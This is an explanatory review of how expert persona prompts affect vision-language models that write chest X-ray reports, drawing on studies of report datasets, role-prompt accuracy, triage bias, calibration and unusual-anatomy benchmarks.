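# Asking a vision-language model to act as a radiologist: persona prompts and the reliability of generated chest X-ray reports

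## Chest X-ray reports and the models that write them

A chest X-ray is a flat picture of the lungs, the heart and the bones around them, made by sending X-rays through the body onto a detector. It is the most common radiological examination in the world, and doctors rely on it to find and follow pneumonia, heart failure and lung cancer. A radiologist, a doctor who specializes in reading medical images, studies the picture and writes a report for the colleague who asked for it. There are not enough radiologists, and Deperrois, Matsuo and colleagues (2025) point out in *RadVLM* that in many countries doctors with less specialized training now do much of this reading, which raises the risk of mistakes.

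The shortage is one reason for the interest in software that writes the report. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and produces text. Given a chest X-ray and a request, it returns something that looks like a radiologist's report. People often begin the request with a persona prompt, or role instruction, which gives the model an identity, such as "You are an experienced radiologist". The output tends to have a radiologist's vocabulary and layout, but neither proves that it describes the patient's chest.

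### What a report contains

Air lets X-rays through and looks dark on the image, while fluid and bone absorb more of them and look gray or white. Healthy lungs therefore look mostly dark, and much of reading a chest X-ray is noticing where they are whiter than they should be. The usual image is a frontal view, sometimes with a second one from the side.

In *CheXpert Plus*, Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues (2024) published 187,711 reports from Stanford and found as many as 11 different sections in them. Most of the medical content is in the findings, which describe what the radiologist observed, and the impression, which gives the conclusion. Shorter sections explain why the patient needed the examination, how the staff took the image, and which earlier images the radiologist consulted. Nearly all the reports have an impression, but only 47,328, about a quarter, have a separate findings section.

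The short entry on earlier images, usually headed "comparison", matters because radiologists read a new X-ray against the patient's last one (the prior study), and much of what they write is about change. One hospital report reprinted in *TIM*, a 2026 paper on a report generator for successive X-rays, describes the heart as "mildly enlarged but unchanged". A model that receives a single image has no basis for the word "unchanged", yet it learns from reports full of such words. Deperrois and colleagues dealt with this by having a language model remove mentions of earlier studies from their training reports. *UniRG-CXR*, the model in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (2026), instead receives the most recent earlier image and its report.

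Radiologists also hedge in their reports. The same white patch can be fluid, infection or collapsed lung tissue, and the image alone is often not enough to tell which, so they write "could reflect" or "most consistent with". Chambon and colleagues used a program to label each of 14 conditions in the Stanford reports as positive, uncertain, negative or not mentioned. For pneumonia, 8.4% of the images had reports labeled uncertain and only 2.7% had reports labeled positive. The reports explicitly ruled out pneumothorax, an air leak around the lung, for 25% of the images and affirmed it for 9%. For most of the rest they did not mention it, so a reader has to guess whether it was absent or the radiologist did not comment on it.

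This section and later ones use an invented case as an example. A radiologist has read a frontal X-ray and written: "Small right pleural effusion. Mild cardiomegaly. No pneumothorax." This is the reference report, against which a generated report is judged.

The pleura is a pair of thin membranes, one covering the lung and the other lining the chest wall, and a pleural effusion is fluid between them. Fluid sinks, so in an upright patient a small effusion collects in the lowest corner of the chest, where the ribs meet the diaphragm, and makes the normally sharp corner look blunt. "Right" means the patient's right, which is the left side of the picture. Cardiomegaly is an enlarged heart. *TIM* gives the usual rule, that the heart takes up more than half the width of the rib cage. A pneumothorax is air between the same two membranes. On an upright film it shows as a fine curved line, the edge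 of a lung that has come away from the chest wall.

The last sentence of the case states that there is no pneumothorax. It is there because a pneumothorax can be an emergency, and the doctor who ordered the image wants to know that somebody looked for one. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (Myronenko, Yang and colleagues, 2025) includes a hospital report with the same small right effusion and enlarged heart, but this patient also has a small pneumothorax and a chest tube. The two reports share most of their vocabulary but describe patients who need different care.

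### From the image to the text

A VLM first shrinks the X-ray. Hospital X-rays often have more than 2,000 pixels on a side, but *UniRG-CXR* works with 512 by 512, and MedGemma, a family of medical models from Google, with 896 by 896. Shrinking could make the fine line of a pneumothorax harder to detect, though the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) found that many medical image tasks worked reasonably well even at 448 by 448.

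The software then cuts the image into small square patches. A vision encoder, which is a neural network for images, turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers that summarizes the patch and its surroundings. A smaller network, the adapter, converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The image then takes up places in the input just as text does. According to Google's *MedGemma 1 model card*, an image becomes 256 tokens, so each one represents an area of about 56 by 56 pixels.

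Developers differ in which of these parts they train. Deperrois and colleagues adjusted the encoder, the adapter and the language model together. In *MAIRA at RRG24*, Srivastav, Ranjit and colleagues (2024) first trained an encoder on almost 900,000 chest X-rays without any text, then froze it and trained only the adapter and the language model on reports.

From here on the language model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the sequence and starts again. For a report of $L$ tokens in answer to a single request, the formula that Deperrois and colleagues give comes to

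$$p(\text{report} \mid \text{image}, \text{prompt}) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(x_i \mid \text{image}, \text{prompt}, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th token. Training consists of showing the model images with radiologists' reports and adjusting its weights until the tokens that the radiologists wrote become more probable.

In the invented case, once the text reads "Small right pleural", a model could supply "effusion" from ordinary radiology phrasing without any image, but only the image can decide between "right" and "left". The formula multiplies both kinds of probability together and does not record where each came from. A fluent sentence may therefore depend heavily on learned expectation, meaning what the model has learned to predict from its training data before it receives an image.

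A role instruction is part of the prompt. In the sample code on the model card, Google puts "You are an expert radiologist." in the system message, which holds standing instructions. The user's request, "Describe this X-ray", and then the image come next. The language model receives all of this as a single sequence, so the role adds a handful of tokens that every later token depends on. The role doesn't change the model's weights, and it can't change the vectors because the encoder in this design uses only the image. Any effect must therefore come from how the language model uses the encoder's output. The next section weighs the evidence on whether the role helps or hurts.

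Other developers leave out the role. Srivastav and colleagues supply the image and ask the model to "provide a description of the findings in the radiology study". Google gave one version of MedGemma only the image, the reason for the examination and the word "findings:", which the model continued as if completing a half-written report. Training had already fixed the kind of text that these two specialist models produce.

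Published prompts that assign a role rarely do only that. The one in *Seeing Like Radiologists* (2026) also asks for a concise and accurate findings section. The prompt in *Corpus Characterization and Inverse Constitutional Fine-Tuning for Style-Aware Radiology Reports* (2026) adds a full layout, in which urgent findings come first and the summary must be one of three fixed phrases. *Transition-Aware best-of-N sampling for Longitudinal Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) gives the model the role of a "radiology report generation model" rather than a radiologist, and forbids disclaimers. If such a prompt produces better reports than a bare request, the improvement may come from the layout rules.

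### General-purpose and specialist models

A general-purpose model is a VLM built for many kinds of tasks, like those behind the well-known chatbots. A specialist model has been trained on medical images and reports. The two differ more in training than in design, since most specialists began as general-purpose models. Google built MedGemma from Gemma 3, Deperrois and colleagues started from LLaVA-OneVision, and *UniRG-CXR* is a further-trained Qwen3-VL. Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) describe one of the newest specialists in *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*. They trained a language model further on radiology reports, trained an image encoder on about six million image-report pairs, and finished with training on clinical question-and-answer conversations. Their model drafts reports from the image, earlier studies and the clinical background.

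The extra training improved scores in Google's 2025 tests, where models had to say whether each of five conditions was present on X-rays from Stanford. The tests used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls with both missed conditions and false alarms. MedGemma, with 4 billion parameters, scored 48.1, compared with 32.6 for the Gemma 3 model of the same size and 26.2 for a Gemma 3 model almost seven times larger. OpenAI's o3, a far larger general-purpose model, scored 40.9. Google was testing its own product, and the general-purpose models have since had successors, so the gap may be different today.

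Deperrois and colleagues compared chest X-ray reports written by several models on four automatic measures. LLaVA-Med, which was trained on many kinds of biomedical images, did worse on all four than the general-purpose LLaVA-OneVision, and every model built for chest X-rays did better than both. The specialist models were trained on a great many chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, which the others largely lacked. Four public collections supply most of these pairs for training, testing or both.

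| Collection | Where the images come from | Images | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston | 377,110 | 227,835 |
| CheXpert Plus | Stanford Hospital, California | 223,228 | 187,711 |
| IU X-ray (also Open-i) | Indiana University | 7,470 | 3,955 |
| ReXGradient-160K | 79 sites in three US health systems | 273,004 | 160,000 |

*MIMIC-CXR* (2019) is the main dataset for this work. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues drew it from 65,379 patients who came to a single emergency department, so a model trained and tested on it is exposed to only one hospital's patients and writing style. Zhang, Acosta and colleagues built *ReXGradient-160K* (2025) with this weakness in mind. They also hold back a private set of 10,000 studies for the leaderboard *ReXrank* (2024), which compares report generators on that set and on the three older collections. Developers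 cannot download the private set, so they cannot train on it by accident.

All four collections are American and in English. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* (Matsuo, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes the main European counterpart, PadChest, which has more than 160,000 images, with reports in Spanish.

Report length also differs between the collections. The average findings section is 102 tokens long at Stanford and about 32 in ReXGradient-160K, and different ways of counting tokens can't explain the whole gap. A model trained on one collection can appear inaccurate on another just because its reports are a different length.

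A more serious problem is that a report is an incomplete record of its image. Chambon and colleagues compared their software's labels with the judgment of radiologists. The best labels reached an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, of 0.93 against radiologists who had read the reports and 0.44 against radiologists who had looked only at the images. Radiologists leave out visible findings and mention things they know from other sources, and a model trained on their reports learns to do the same.

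### What people use a simulated radiologist for

The obvious use for these models is drafting reports, which a radiologist checks against the image, edits and signs. The system of Myronenko and colleagues produces a structured report that can go straight into the hospital's software after the radiologist corrects it, and a longer text that describes the image region by region.

To get that longer text, Myronenko and colleagues had to teach the model how a radiologist thinks aloud. Human radiologists recorded themselves reading 100 X-rays, spending seven to twelve minutes on each, but this was far too little data for training. A text-only language model therefore played the radiologist, rewriting 100,000 MIMIC-CXR reports in the same first-person manner without seeing the images. The original hospital report with the chest tube does not mention the collarbones, shoulder blades or ribs, but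 the rewritten version describes them all as normal. Myronenko and colleagues accept some noise of this kind to get more training data.

Other researchers have also used language models to write training text. Deperrois and colleagues had a text-only model write about 80,000 conversations in which an assistant answers questions as though it were looking at the X-ray. In *A Generative Foundation Model for Chest Radiography*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to turn labels and patient data into radiological descriptions for about 960,000 images. They then used this collection to train a model that generates artificial X-rays. They warn that the descriptions may contain invented details, and they trained the model a second time on real reports.

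Researchers also use models for evaluations that would otherwise need a human reader. Deperrois and colleagues had GPT-4o grade other models' answers from 0 to 10 using the radiologist's report, not the image. Srivastav and colleagues had GPT-4 choose the best of several generated reports for the same patient, partly by how closely the style matched a radiologist's.

Patients are the last group of users. They can upload a copy of their own X-ray to a general-purpose chatbot and ask what it shows, with or without telling the model to answer as a radiologist. No radiologist checks the answer before the patient reads it, and the model usually gets neither the earlier images nor the reason for the examination. The prompt in *Transition-Aware best-of-N sampling* includes a ban on phrases such as "consult a doctor", which is sensible for a draft that a radiologist will review. A patient who copied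 that prompt from the internet would be telling the model not to advise them to show the image to a doctor.

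## What an instruction to act as an expert changes in a model's answers

Giving a model an expert role is standard advice. *Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) cites a recommendation in Google's developer guide, an Anthropic template that reads "You are an expert AI tax analyst", and OpenAI's suggestion "You are a world-class Python developer". "You are an experienced radiologist" follows the same pattern. In controlled tests, such a sentence affects a model's writing much more reliably than its accuracy.

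### Why a role might help and what it cannot add

A language model learns from text by many kinds of writers. On chest pain, that text includes both cardiologists' articles and strangers' guesses on forums, and predicting the next word well depends partly on recognizing which kind of writer produced the text. Models therefore learn to simulate the characters in their training data, according to *Personascope*, a post on measuring how deeply models adopt roles. An instruction to act as an expert tells the model which character to simulate, which makes expert-like text more probable. Experts are right more often than strangers on a forum, so correct answers might become more probable too.

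Telling a model to act as an expert adds no facts, and it can't restore detail that an X-ray lost when the software shrank it. At best, the role brings out something the model already learned in training. A model acquires most of its factual knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict vast amounts of ordinary text. Later, in instruction tuning, developers teach it to follow requests, keep to a tone or format and refuse harmful tasks. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) argue in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* that roles work through this later stage, so they strengthen the behaviors learned there and may interfere with recalling facts.

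Their evidence comes from comparing answers, and they did not trace the effect inside the network. One result that fits the argument well comes from two models that had lost their safety training when developers retrained them on another model's reasoning. Telling these models to act as a safety monitor left their refusal rate on harmful requests at or near zero.

### What changes apart from correctness

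*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of a role using real chatbot conversations in which the user had assigned one. The researchers made two versions of each request that differed only in whether they included the role. Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered both versions. A language model graded the answers against checklists, and it agreed with three human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other.

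With the role, most models gave answers with more expert depth, meaning they set priorities and weighed trade-offs and exceptions as a specialist would. Depth scores rose by 18 to 20 points out of 100 for four Qwen models and by about 8 for GPT-5.4, but did not rise for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one example, the user wanted a program to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in patients with brain or spinal cord injuries. The plain request produced a generic answer. When the request included "as a data scientist", the answer included a useful warning that large amounts of fluid, the standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury. The deeper answers were not demonstrably more accurate, because the role's effect on factual accuracy was positive or negative depending on which model did the grading.

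When told to act as an expert, all eight models became 17 to 30 points worse at following explicit rules, such as a word limit or a forbidden word. A program checked compliance, so graders' preferences could not affect the scores, and longer answers did not explain the drop. Compliance fell most for rules about an answer's content and less for rules about its layout. Published prompts for X-ray reports often combine a role with both kinds of rules, so the role may make a model less likely to follow them.

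Hu and colleagues report the apparently opposite result, that expert roles improve formatting, but they had a model grade the general quality of each answer. A tidy answer can score well on that measure and still break the user's rules. When asked to draft an email to a supervisor, one model scored 7 out of 10 without a role. When told to act as a professional writer, it added a subject line and three numbered points and scored 9.

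Answers written in a role also tended to be longer, and in six of the eight models they contained slightly more details that nothing in the request supported. In the largest Qwen model, a third of these unsupported details were statistics and a quarter were names of institutions or other entities. The increase was at most 2.5 points, and it disappeared once Ji, Lee and colleagues took length into account, since longer answers have more room for unsupported details. The same should hold for X-ray reports, where each additional sentence about a rib or a collarbone can be false.

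*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports experiments in which people had more confidence in a model's answer when its explanation was longer, but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

A role can also change how sure the model sounds. In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o multiple-choice science questions ranging from high school to doctoral level. For each set of ten questions, they asked the model to estimate how many it could answer correctly, and separately asked for the answers. All three models gave higher estimates when told to act as an expert and lower ones when told to act as a layman, while their scores stayed about the same.

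The earlier paper *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that it made almost no difference whether the prompt began "You are a confident GPT" or "You are a cautious GPT". A claim of expertise may therefore have more influence than an adjective, though the two tests also used different models and methods. If the effect carries over to radiology, an expert role could remove phrases such as "could reflect" without improving the reading, and the doctor would lose a useful warning.

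Finally, a role can affect whether a model answers at all, even though it doesn't change the model's knowledge. When Basil and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash that it was an expert in an unrelated field, it refused on average 10.56 of 25 attempts per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. Hu and colleagues gave one model the role of a safety monitor, which raised its refusal rate for jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) from 53.2% to 70.9%.

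### Tests on questions with known answers

Most tests of correctness use exam questions. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (2024), Zheng, Pei and colleagues combined 162 roles with 2,410 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice collection that covers subjects from law to medicine. The roles included 112 occupations as well as relationships such as "mother". Across models from four open families, no role did significantly better than a prompt without a role, and some did worse. Roles that matched the subject of the question scored only 0.4 percentage points higher than roles that didn't.

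When Zheng and colleagues picked the best role for each question with hindsight, accuracy rose significantly. Some of that gain must be luck, because a model given 162 tries at a four-option question will sometimes pick the right option by chance. They then trained software to predict the best role in advance, and it did little better than choosing a role at random.

Those models are now outdated, but the result has largely held up. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) provides the later evidence most favorable to expert roles. It tested nine open models on 27 tasks in factual knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Expert roles either helped or made no significant difference in 78% to 100% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of role. Narrow roles written for the individual question, such as "expert in Minoan civilization" instead of "expert in history",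 did best on average. But Gemma 2 27B did worse with them in 22% of the tasks and better in half as many.

Giving the same models a name or a favorite color, which should not matter, also lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case. The typical effect is smaller, because Luz de Araujo and colleagues scored each model on the worst of twelve names or six colors. Still, if "Your favorite color is green" can change the score, a gain of a few points from "You are an expert" may have little to do with expertise.

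Basil and colleagues tested six newer models from OpenAI and Google on two harder sets. One was GPQA Diamond, 198 doctoral-level science questions on which people with a PhD in the field score 65%. The other was 300 questions selected from MMLU-Pro in engineering, law and chemistry, with ten options each. Every model answered every question 25 times under each prompt, so lucky guesses averaged out. For a physics question, a prompt could ask the model to act as an expert in physics, mathematics or economics. Other prompts asked it to act as a layperson, a young child, or a toddler who thinks the moon is made of cheese.

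On GPQA Diamond, no expert role reliably beat the baseline in any model, even when the expert's field matched the questions. On MMLU-Pro, only Gemini 2.0 Flash improved, by about 9 points with the engineering expert, and Basil and colleagues counted nine significant losses. The three roles with little knowledge often lowered scores, and o4-mini did worse with all of them. However, the young child role raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on GPQA Diamond by about 10 points. Basil and colleagues treat each of these gains as a quirk of the model involved, which seems right because with this many comparisons, a few large differences will turn up in either direction.

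The baseline prompt included the instruction "You are a very intelligent assistant", so the test measured what a claim of expertise adds to a prompt that already calls the model intelligent. The expert role might have looked a little better against a blank prompt.

Hu and colleagues found clearer harm from role prompts, but in much smaller models. Accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% without a role to 68.0% with a role of about five tokens, and to 66.3% with a description of about 150 tokens. One open-ended question asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice. Without a role, the model excluded the one outcome of 36 that is too low and correctly answered 35/36. When told to act as a mathematician, it counted nine outcomes and answered incorrectly.

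Llama 3.1 8B had the largest fall, from 68.4% to 46.3%. On social science questions it dropped from 77.3% to 21.8%, although a model with no knowledge of the subject would score about 25% by guessing among the four options. More likely, the long role disrupted the model's choice of a letter, since Hu and colleagues compared the probabilities of A, B, C and D directly and gave the model no room to work out an answer. The role for those questions was a 150-token description of a helpful assistant rather than a subject expert. This result is weak evidence about how a large current model that reasons before it answers would perform.

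Since roles helped with some requests and hurt with others, Hu and colleagues built a system, PRISM, that applies them selectively. The model writes practice questions for twelve roles, answers each with and without the role, and compares the two answers in both orders. The answer with the role wins only if the model picks it both times. PRISM uses the winning answers to train a small set of extra weights that reproduces the expert style without the role prompt, along with a gate that switches these weights on or off for each request.

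After training, the gate did so for about 6% of MMLU questions and about three quarters of safety prompts. Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy on MMLU stayed at 71.7%, and its average over all the tests rose from 71.8 to 73.5, compared with 72.2 for ordinary expert prompts. All of these tests used only text. An X-ray report would be a difficult case for such a gate, because a single answer needs both the expert's phrasing and correct recognition of what is on the image.

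### Emergency and routine patients

Exam questions leave out a large part of clinical work, triage, which means deciding how urgent a case is. *The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) tested how assigned roles affect triage by five medical language models, MedGemma 27B and four versions of HuatuoGPT-o1. The models read written case descriptions and chose one of three letters, for staying at home, seeking routine care or seeking emergency care. One set of cases came from 1,466 emergency department patients with a suspected stroke or transient ischemic attack (a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain), and the other had 201 routine cases.

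Abdullahi and colleagues compared two medical roles, an emergency physician and an emergency nurse, with a "helpful assistant" role and with no role. Each role was a single sentence in the system message, "You are a" followed by the identity. On emergency cases, the medical roles raised accuracy by up to about 20 percentage points. They also improved calibration, which is how closely the probabilities a model gives its answers match how often those answers are right. On routine cases, the same roles lowered accuracy by about 10 points and made calibration worse.

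Abdullahi and colleagues also tried to adjust the physician's attitude to risk by describing the role as bold or cautious. The adjectives changed the models' answers, but not always in the direction their meaning suggests. HuatuoGPT-72B chose "emergency" more often as a cautious physician (72% of cases) than as a bold one (69%), as one would expect. But MedGemma 27B chose it less often as a cautious physician (85%) than as a bold one (87%). In some models, both versions chose "emergency" more often than the plain physician did.

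Three clinicians then compared pairs of answers, one written in a medical role and one without, not knowing which was which. Two were physicians with more than ten years of practice, one was a recent graduate, and all three are co-authors of the paper. Part of this test used a separate set of patient questions designed to elicit unsafe advice. Among choices made with at least 50% confidence, the clinicians preferred the medical role's answer on safety 77.5% of the time.

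Their agreement with each other on safety was moderate, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.43. Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If two people would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.43 means they agree in about seven cases out of ten. This kappa is based on only 16 answers. It measures agreement on which piece of advice was safer, not whether the triage decisions were correct. When the clinicians compared the reasoning behind the triage decisions, they had low confidence in 95.9% of their responses, too many for a meaningful kappa.

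The sample also favored clear differences, because Abdullahi and colleagues chose only cases in which three language models had all preferred the same answer, half of them for the medical role and half against it. Over the full set of patient questions, the language models ranked the medical roles higher on average, but there were exceptions. On questions that invite a chatbot to practice medicine without a license, HuatuoGPT-70B ranked higher for both safety and helpfulness without a role than as an emergency physician. A patient who uploads an X-ray and tells a chatbot to be a radiologist is making a similar request.

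### Better judgment or a shift toward "emergency"

The gain in emergency cases and the loss in routine ones could have a single cause. The medical role may only make the model more likely to choose "emergency", without helping it tell urgent cases from harmless ones. That would raise its accuracy where most patients are emergencies and lower it where few are.

An invented example with two categories, ill and healthy, makes the arithmetic plain. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients that a model calls ill, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it calls healthy. If $\pi$ is the share of patients who are ill, then

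$$\text{accuracy} = \pi \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \pi) \times \text{specificity}$$

Without a role, the model has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. The role lowers the threshold for calling someone ill, so sensitivity rises to 80% and specificity falls to 80%.

| | Without the role | With the role |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 70% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 80% |
| Accuracy where 20% of patients are ill | 86% | 80% |
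| Accuracy where 80% of patients are ill | 74% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | 80% | 80% |

Among 1,000 patients of whom 200 are ill, the model with the role finds 20 more ill patients and raises 80 more false alarms, so accuracy falls by 6 points. If 800 are ill, it finds 80 more and raises only 20 more false alarms, so accuracy rises by 6 points. Balanced accuracy, the mean of sensitivity and specificity, does not depend on how many patients are ill, and it is 80% with or without the role. Someone who tested the role only in the second group would wrongly conclude that it made the model better at diagnosis.

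Several results in *The Persona Paradox* suggest such a shift. Medical roles increased the share of all cases that a model labeled "emergency", by as much as 21 percentage points in HuatuoGPT-7B. They also increased the number of false alarms for each missed emergency. The change in calibration is also consistent with a shift, because a model that puts more probability on "emergency" will look better calibrated among patients who mostly need emergency care and worse among those who mostly don't.

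These results do not rule out some improvement in judgment. Abdullahi and colleagues do not report the share of true emergencies among the 1,466 patients, so readers cannot calculate how much of the gain would come from simply calling more cases emergencies. Better judgment would reduce both false alarms and missed emergencies, but accuracy on routine cases fell, so better judgment is unlikely to explain the whole gain. A shift toward calling more cases emergencies may be welcome in an emergency department, where missing a stroke is much worse than examining a patient who turns out to be well.

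Balanced accuracy would help separate the two explanations, but imperfectly, because it can also change when only the threshold moves. A stricter method compares the model's probabilities with and without the role at every possible threshold. If the role only moves the threshold, both sets of results lie on the same curve of sensitivity against specificity. Abdullahi and colleagues computed these probabilities for each letter and used them to measure calibration.

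Language models tend to overstate urgency in triage even when they are asked directly. In *ALLMTS* (2026), Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues found that models rated up to 44% of 566 invented cases as more urgent than they were. Accuracy rose from 47% to 95% when a model worked through telephone nurses' guidelines question by question instead of giving its own verdict. The cases were written to test those guidelines, which favors the method, but the gain is far larger than any from assigning a role in the tests above.

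## Tests of the expert role on medical images

When researchers add an expert role to a prompt and change nothing else, vision-language models read medical images about as well as before. The best-controlled evidence comes from yes-or-no questions about photographs of the retina. Text-only work has found similar results. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026), for example, found small overall differences but a clear change in style across 38 expert roles. One study with a much longer role prompt reports large gains, including on chest X-rays, but its two prompts seem to have differed in more than the role. No study appears to have tested the effect of the role alone on chest X-ray reports.

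### Large gains from an assigned physician

The most favorable result for role prompts comes from Zhou, Song and Shen (2025), in *MAM*. As a first step toward a system in which copies of a model play the members of a hospital team, they tested whether a physician's role helps a single model. They gave models ten sets of medical questions, once with a "direct" prompt and once with a prompt that assigned a role. The role prompt did better on all ten sets, by 5.0 to 38.5 percentage points. The largest gain was on a text-only set, but five of the sets used images, all answered by HuatuoGPT-Vision, a specialist model with 7 billion parameters.

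| Image set | Cases | Direct prompt | Assigned role | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (NIH) | 215 | 12.6% | 50.7% | 38.1 |
| Lesions on CT scans (DeepLesion) | 225 | 11.1% | 40.0% | 28.9 |
| Brain tumors on MRI | 394 | 80.2% | 98.2% | 18.0 |
| Tissue under the microscope (PathVQA) | 200 | 40.1% | 46.6% | 6.5 |
| Mixed medical images (PMC-VQA) | 200 | 24.0% | 29.0% | 5.0 |

Accuracy on chest X-rays quadrupled, a far larger gain than in any other study of roles. However, the appendix shows that the role prompt included much more than a role. After "You are a" and the name of the role, it lists responsibilities that the model wrote in an earlier step. It then gives the type of case and asks for an answer in a fixed layout, with an initial assessment, several possible answers with a reason for each, and a conclusion. The appendix doesn't include the direct prompt, so readers can't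 check how many of these elements it shared.

Any of them could raise accuracy without a role. Weighing several answers before choosing one is a kind of step-by-step reasoning. The type of case may matter even more. The system finds it by asking the model which part of the body the image shows and offering nine options, eight of which are the labels the model has to choose from in the appendix's DeepLesion example. If Zhou and colleagues filled in the type this way during the test, the role prompt contained the model's own earlier answer to nearly the same question.

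The baseline also looks weak. The DeepLesion cases came from nine categories, and the direct prompt scored 11.1%, about what a model would get by guessing, so the prompt may have failed to make the task clear.

Zhou and colleagues found smaller gains in a second experiment in the same paper, which started from the same direct prompt and added the parts of their system one at a time. Adding roles raised accuracy on the chest X-rays to 36.0%, compared with 50.7% in the first experiment. On MedQA, a set of written exam questions, it raised accuracy from 30.8% to 31.0%, far below the first experiment's 50.6%. The gain from assigning a role evidently depends a great deal on how the role is set up.

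The last addition, a web search, raised accuracy on the chest X-rays from 38.6% to 58.6%. But the search results contained the correct answer for only 12.1% of the X-ray questions, and the system got 46.2% of those right, less than its overall accuracy. Finding the answer online can therefore explain only a small part of the 20-point gain. Something else about the longer process helped, and it may also explain the gains from the roles.

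### Changing only the role

*FOCUS* (Restrepo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes the kind of comparison that *MAM* lacks. It is a benchmark of ten public collections of retina photographs. The models answer yes or no to whether a photograph shows damage from diabetes, diabetic damage serious enough to refer the patient to a specialist, or the optic nerve damage typical of glaucoma. Two experts, one of them an ophthalmologist, wrote the prompts. In a side test on six models, Restrepo and colleagues added "You are an expert ophthalmologist" without changing the clinical question or the requested answer.

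They measured the result with the AUROC, the area under the curve of sensitivity against specificity at every possible threshold. It uses the probability that the model gives to "yes" as a score $s$ for each image. If $s_+$ is the score of a randomly chosen diseased eye and $s_-$ that of a randomly chosen healthy one, then

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_+ > s_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_+ = s_-)$$

A model that guesses gets an AUROC of 0.5, and one that ranks every diseased eye above every healthy eye gets 1. A role that only makes the model answer "yes" more often doesn't change the ranking or the AUROC, so it provides the check that the triage study lacked.

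| Model | Original prompt | With the expert role | Yes/no instruction moved to the front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.651 | 0.651 | 0.638 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.722 | 0.722 | 0.721 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.770 | 0.769 | 0.767 |
| MedGemma 4B | 0.806 | 0.804 | 0.786 |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 0.806 | 0.790 | 0.797 |
| LLaVA-NeXT 8B | 0.593 | 0.573 | 0.609 |

The expert role did not change the scores of two models and slightly lowered those of four. The largest drop, 0.020, was in LLaVA-NeXT, whose first-word probabilities are an unreliable measure because it often began its answer with a blank space. Moving the yes/no instruction to the front of the prompt changed the scores by about as much as the role did, and there is no reason to think that either change affected what the models could detect in the images. Medical training had a much larger effect. MedGemma 27B scored 0.119 higher than Gemma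 3 27B, the general-purpose model of the same size, a difference about six times the largest effect of the role.

The role had slightly better results on calibration. Restrepo and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error, where lower is better. The error fell in four models and rose very slightly in two. The only sizable improvement was in Qwen3-VL, from 0.373 to 0.318, and moving the instruction gave that model more than half of that improvement.

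The test has two limits as evidence about chest X-ray reports. The published comparison does not give sensitivity and specificity, so the role may have made some models say "yes" more often without affecting the AUROC. The test also asked for one-word answers about an eye, which cannot show the things a role changes most, such as length, layout and confidence of tone.

### Unusual anatomy

An expert role might be most useful where a model's learned expectations are wrong, since a real expert knows that some patients have unusual anatomy. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) introduces AdversarialAnatomyBench, a benchmark for such cases with 200 images, including X-rays, CT and MRI scans, ultrasound images and photographs. Half show unusual anatomy, and the other half show the same body parts in their typical form. The unusual cases include a sixth finger, horseshoe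 kidney (the two kidneys are joined at their lower ends, in about 1 in 500 people) and situs inversus (the organs are a mirror image of the usual arrangement, in about 1 in 10,000).

The 34 questions are deliberately easy, such as how many fingers there are or on which side of the body the tip of the heart lies. For the atypical images, the correct answer always differs from the answer for most people. A model that ignores the image and answers as if the body were typical therefore does well on the typical half and gets every question wrong on the atypical half.

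With a neutral prompt, 25 models averaged 71% on typical images and 28% on atypical ones. GPT-5 scored highest on the atypical images, with 43.9%, but scored 79.9% on the typical ones. Three medical students with little radiology experience averaged 83.0% on the atypical images and 91.2% on the typical ones, so the unusual features were not hard to see.

Most of the models' mistakes were answers that would be correct for a normal body. Their answer was two kidneys in 96% of cases where the kidneys had fused into one, and five fingers in 74% of cases with more than five. Mayer and colleagues define the bias rate as the share of atypical images that get the typical answer. It was 49.1% for GPT-5 and 11.7% for the students.

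Increasing model size barely improved accuracy on atypical images. Between the smallest and largest Qwen3-VL models (2 and 235 billion parameters), it rose from 25.0% to 25.9%, while accuracy on typical images rose from 71.0% to 78.0%. Giving GPT-5 more time to reason made no difference to its accuracy on atypical images. Medical training didn't help on these images either. MedGemma 4B scored 33.0%, compared with 37.0% for the general-purpose Gemma 3 4B, although MedGemma was far ahead on typical images.

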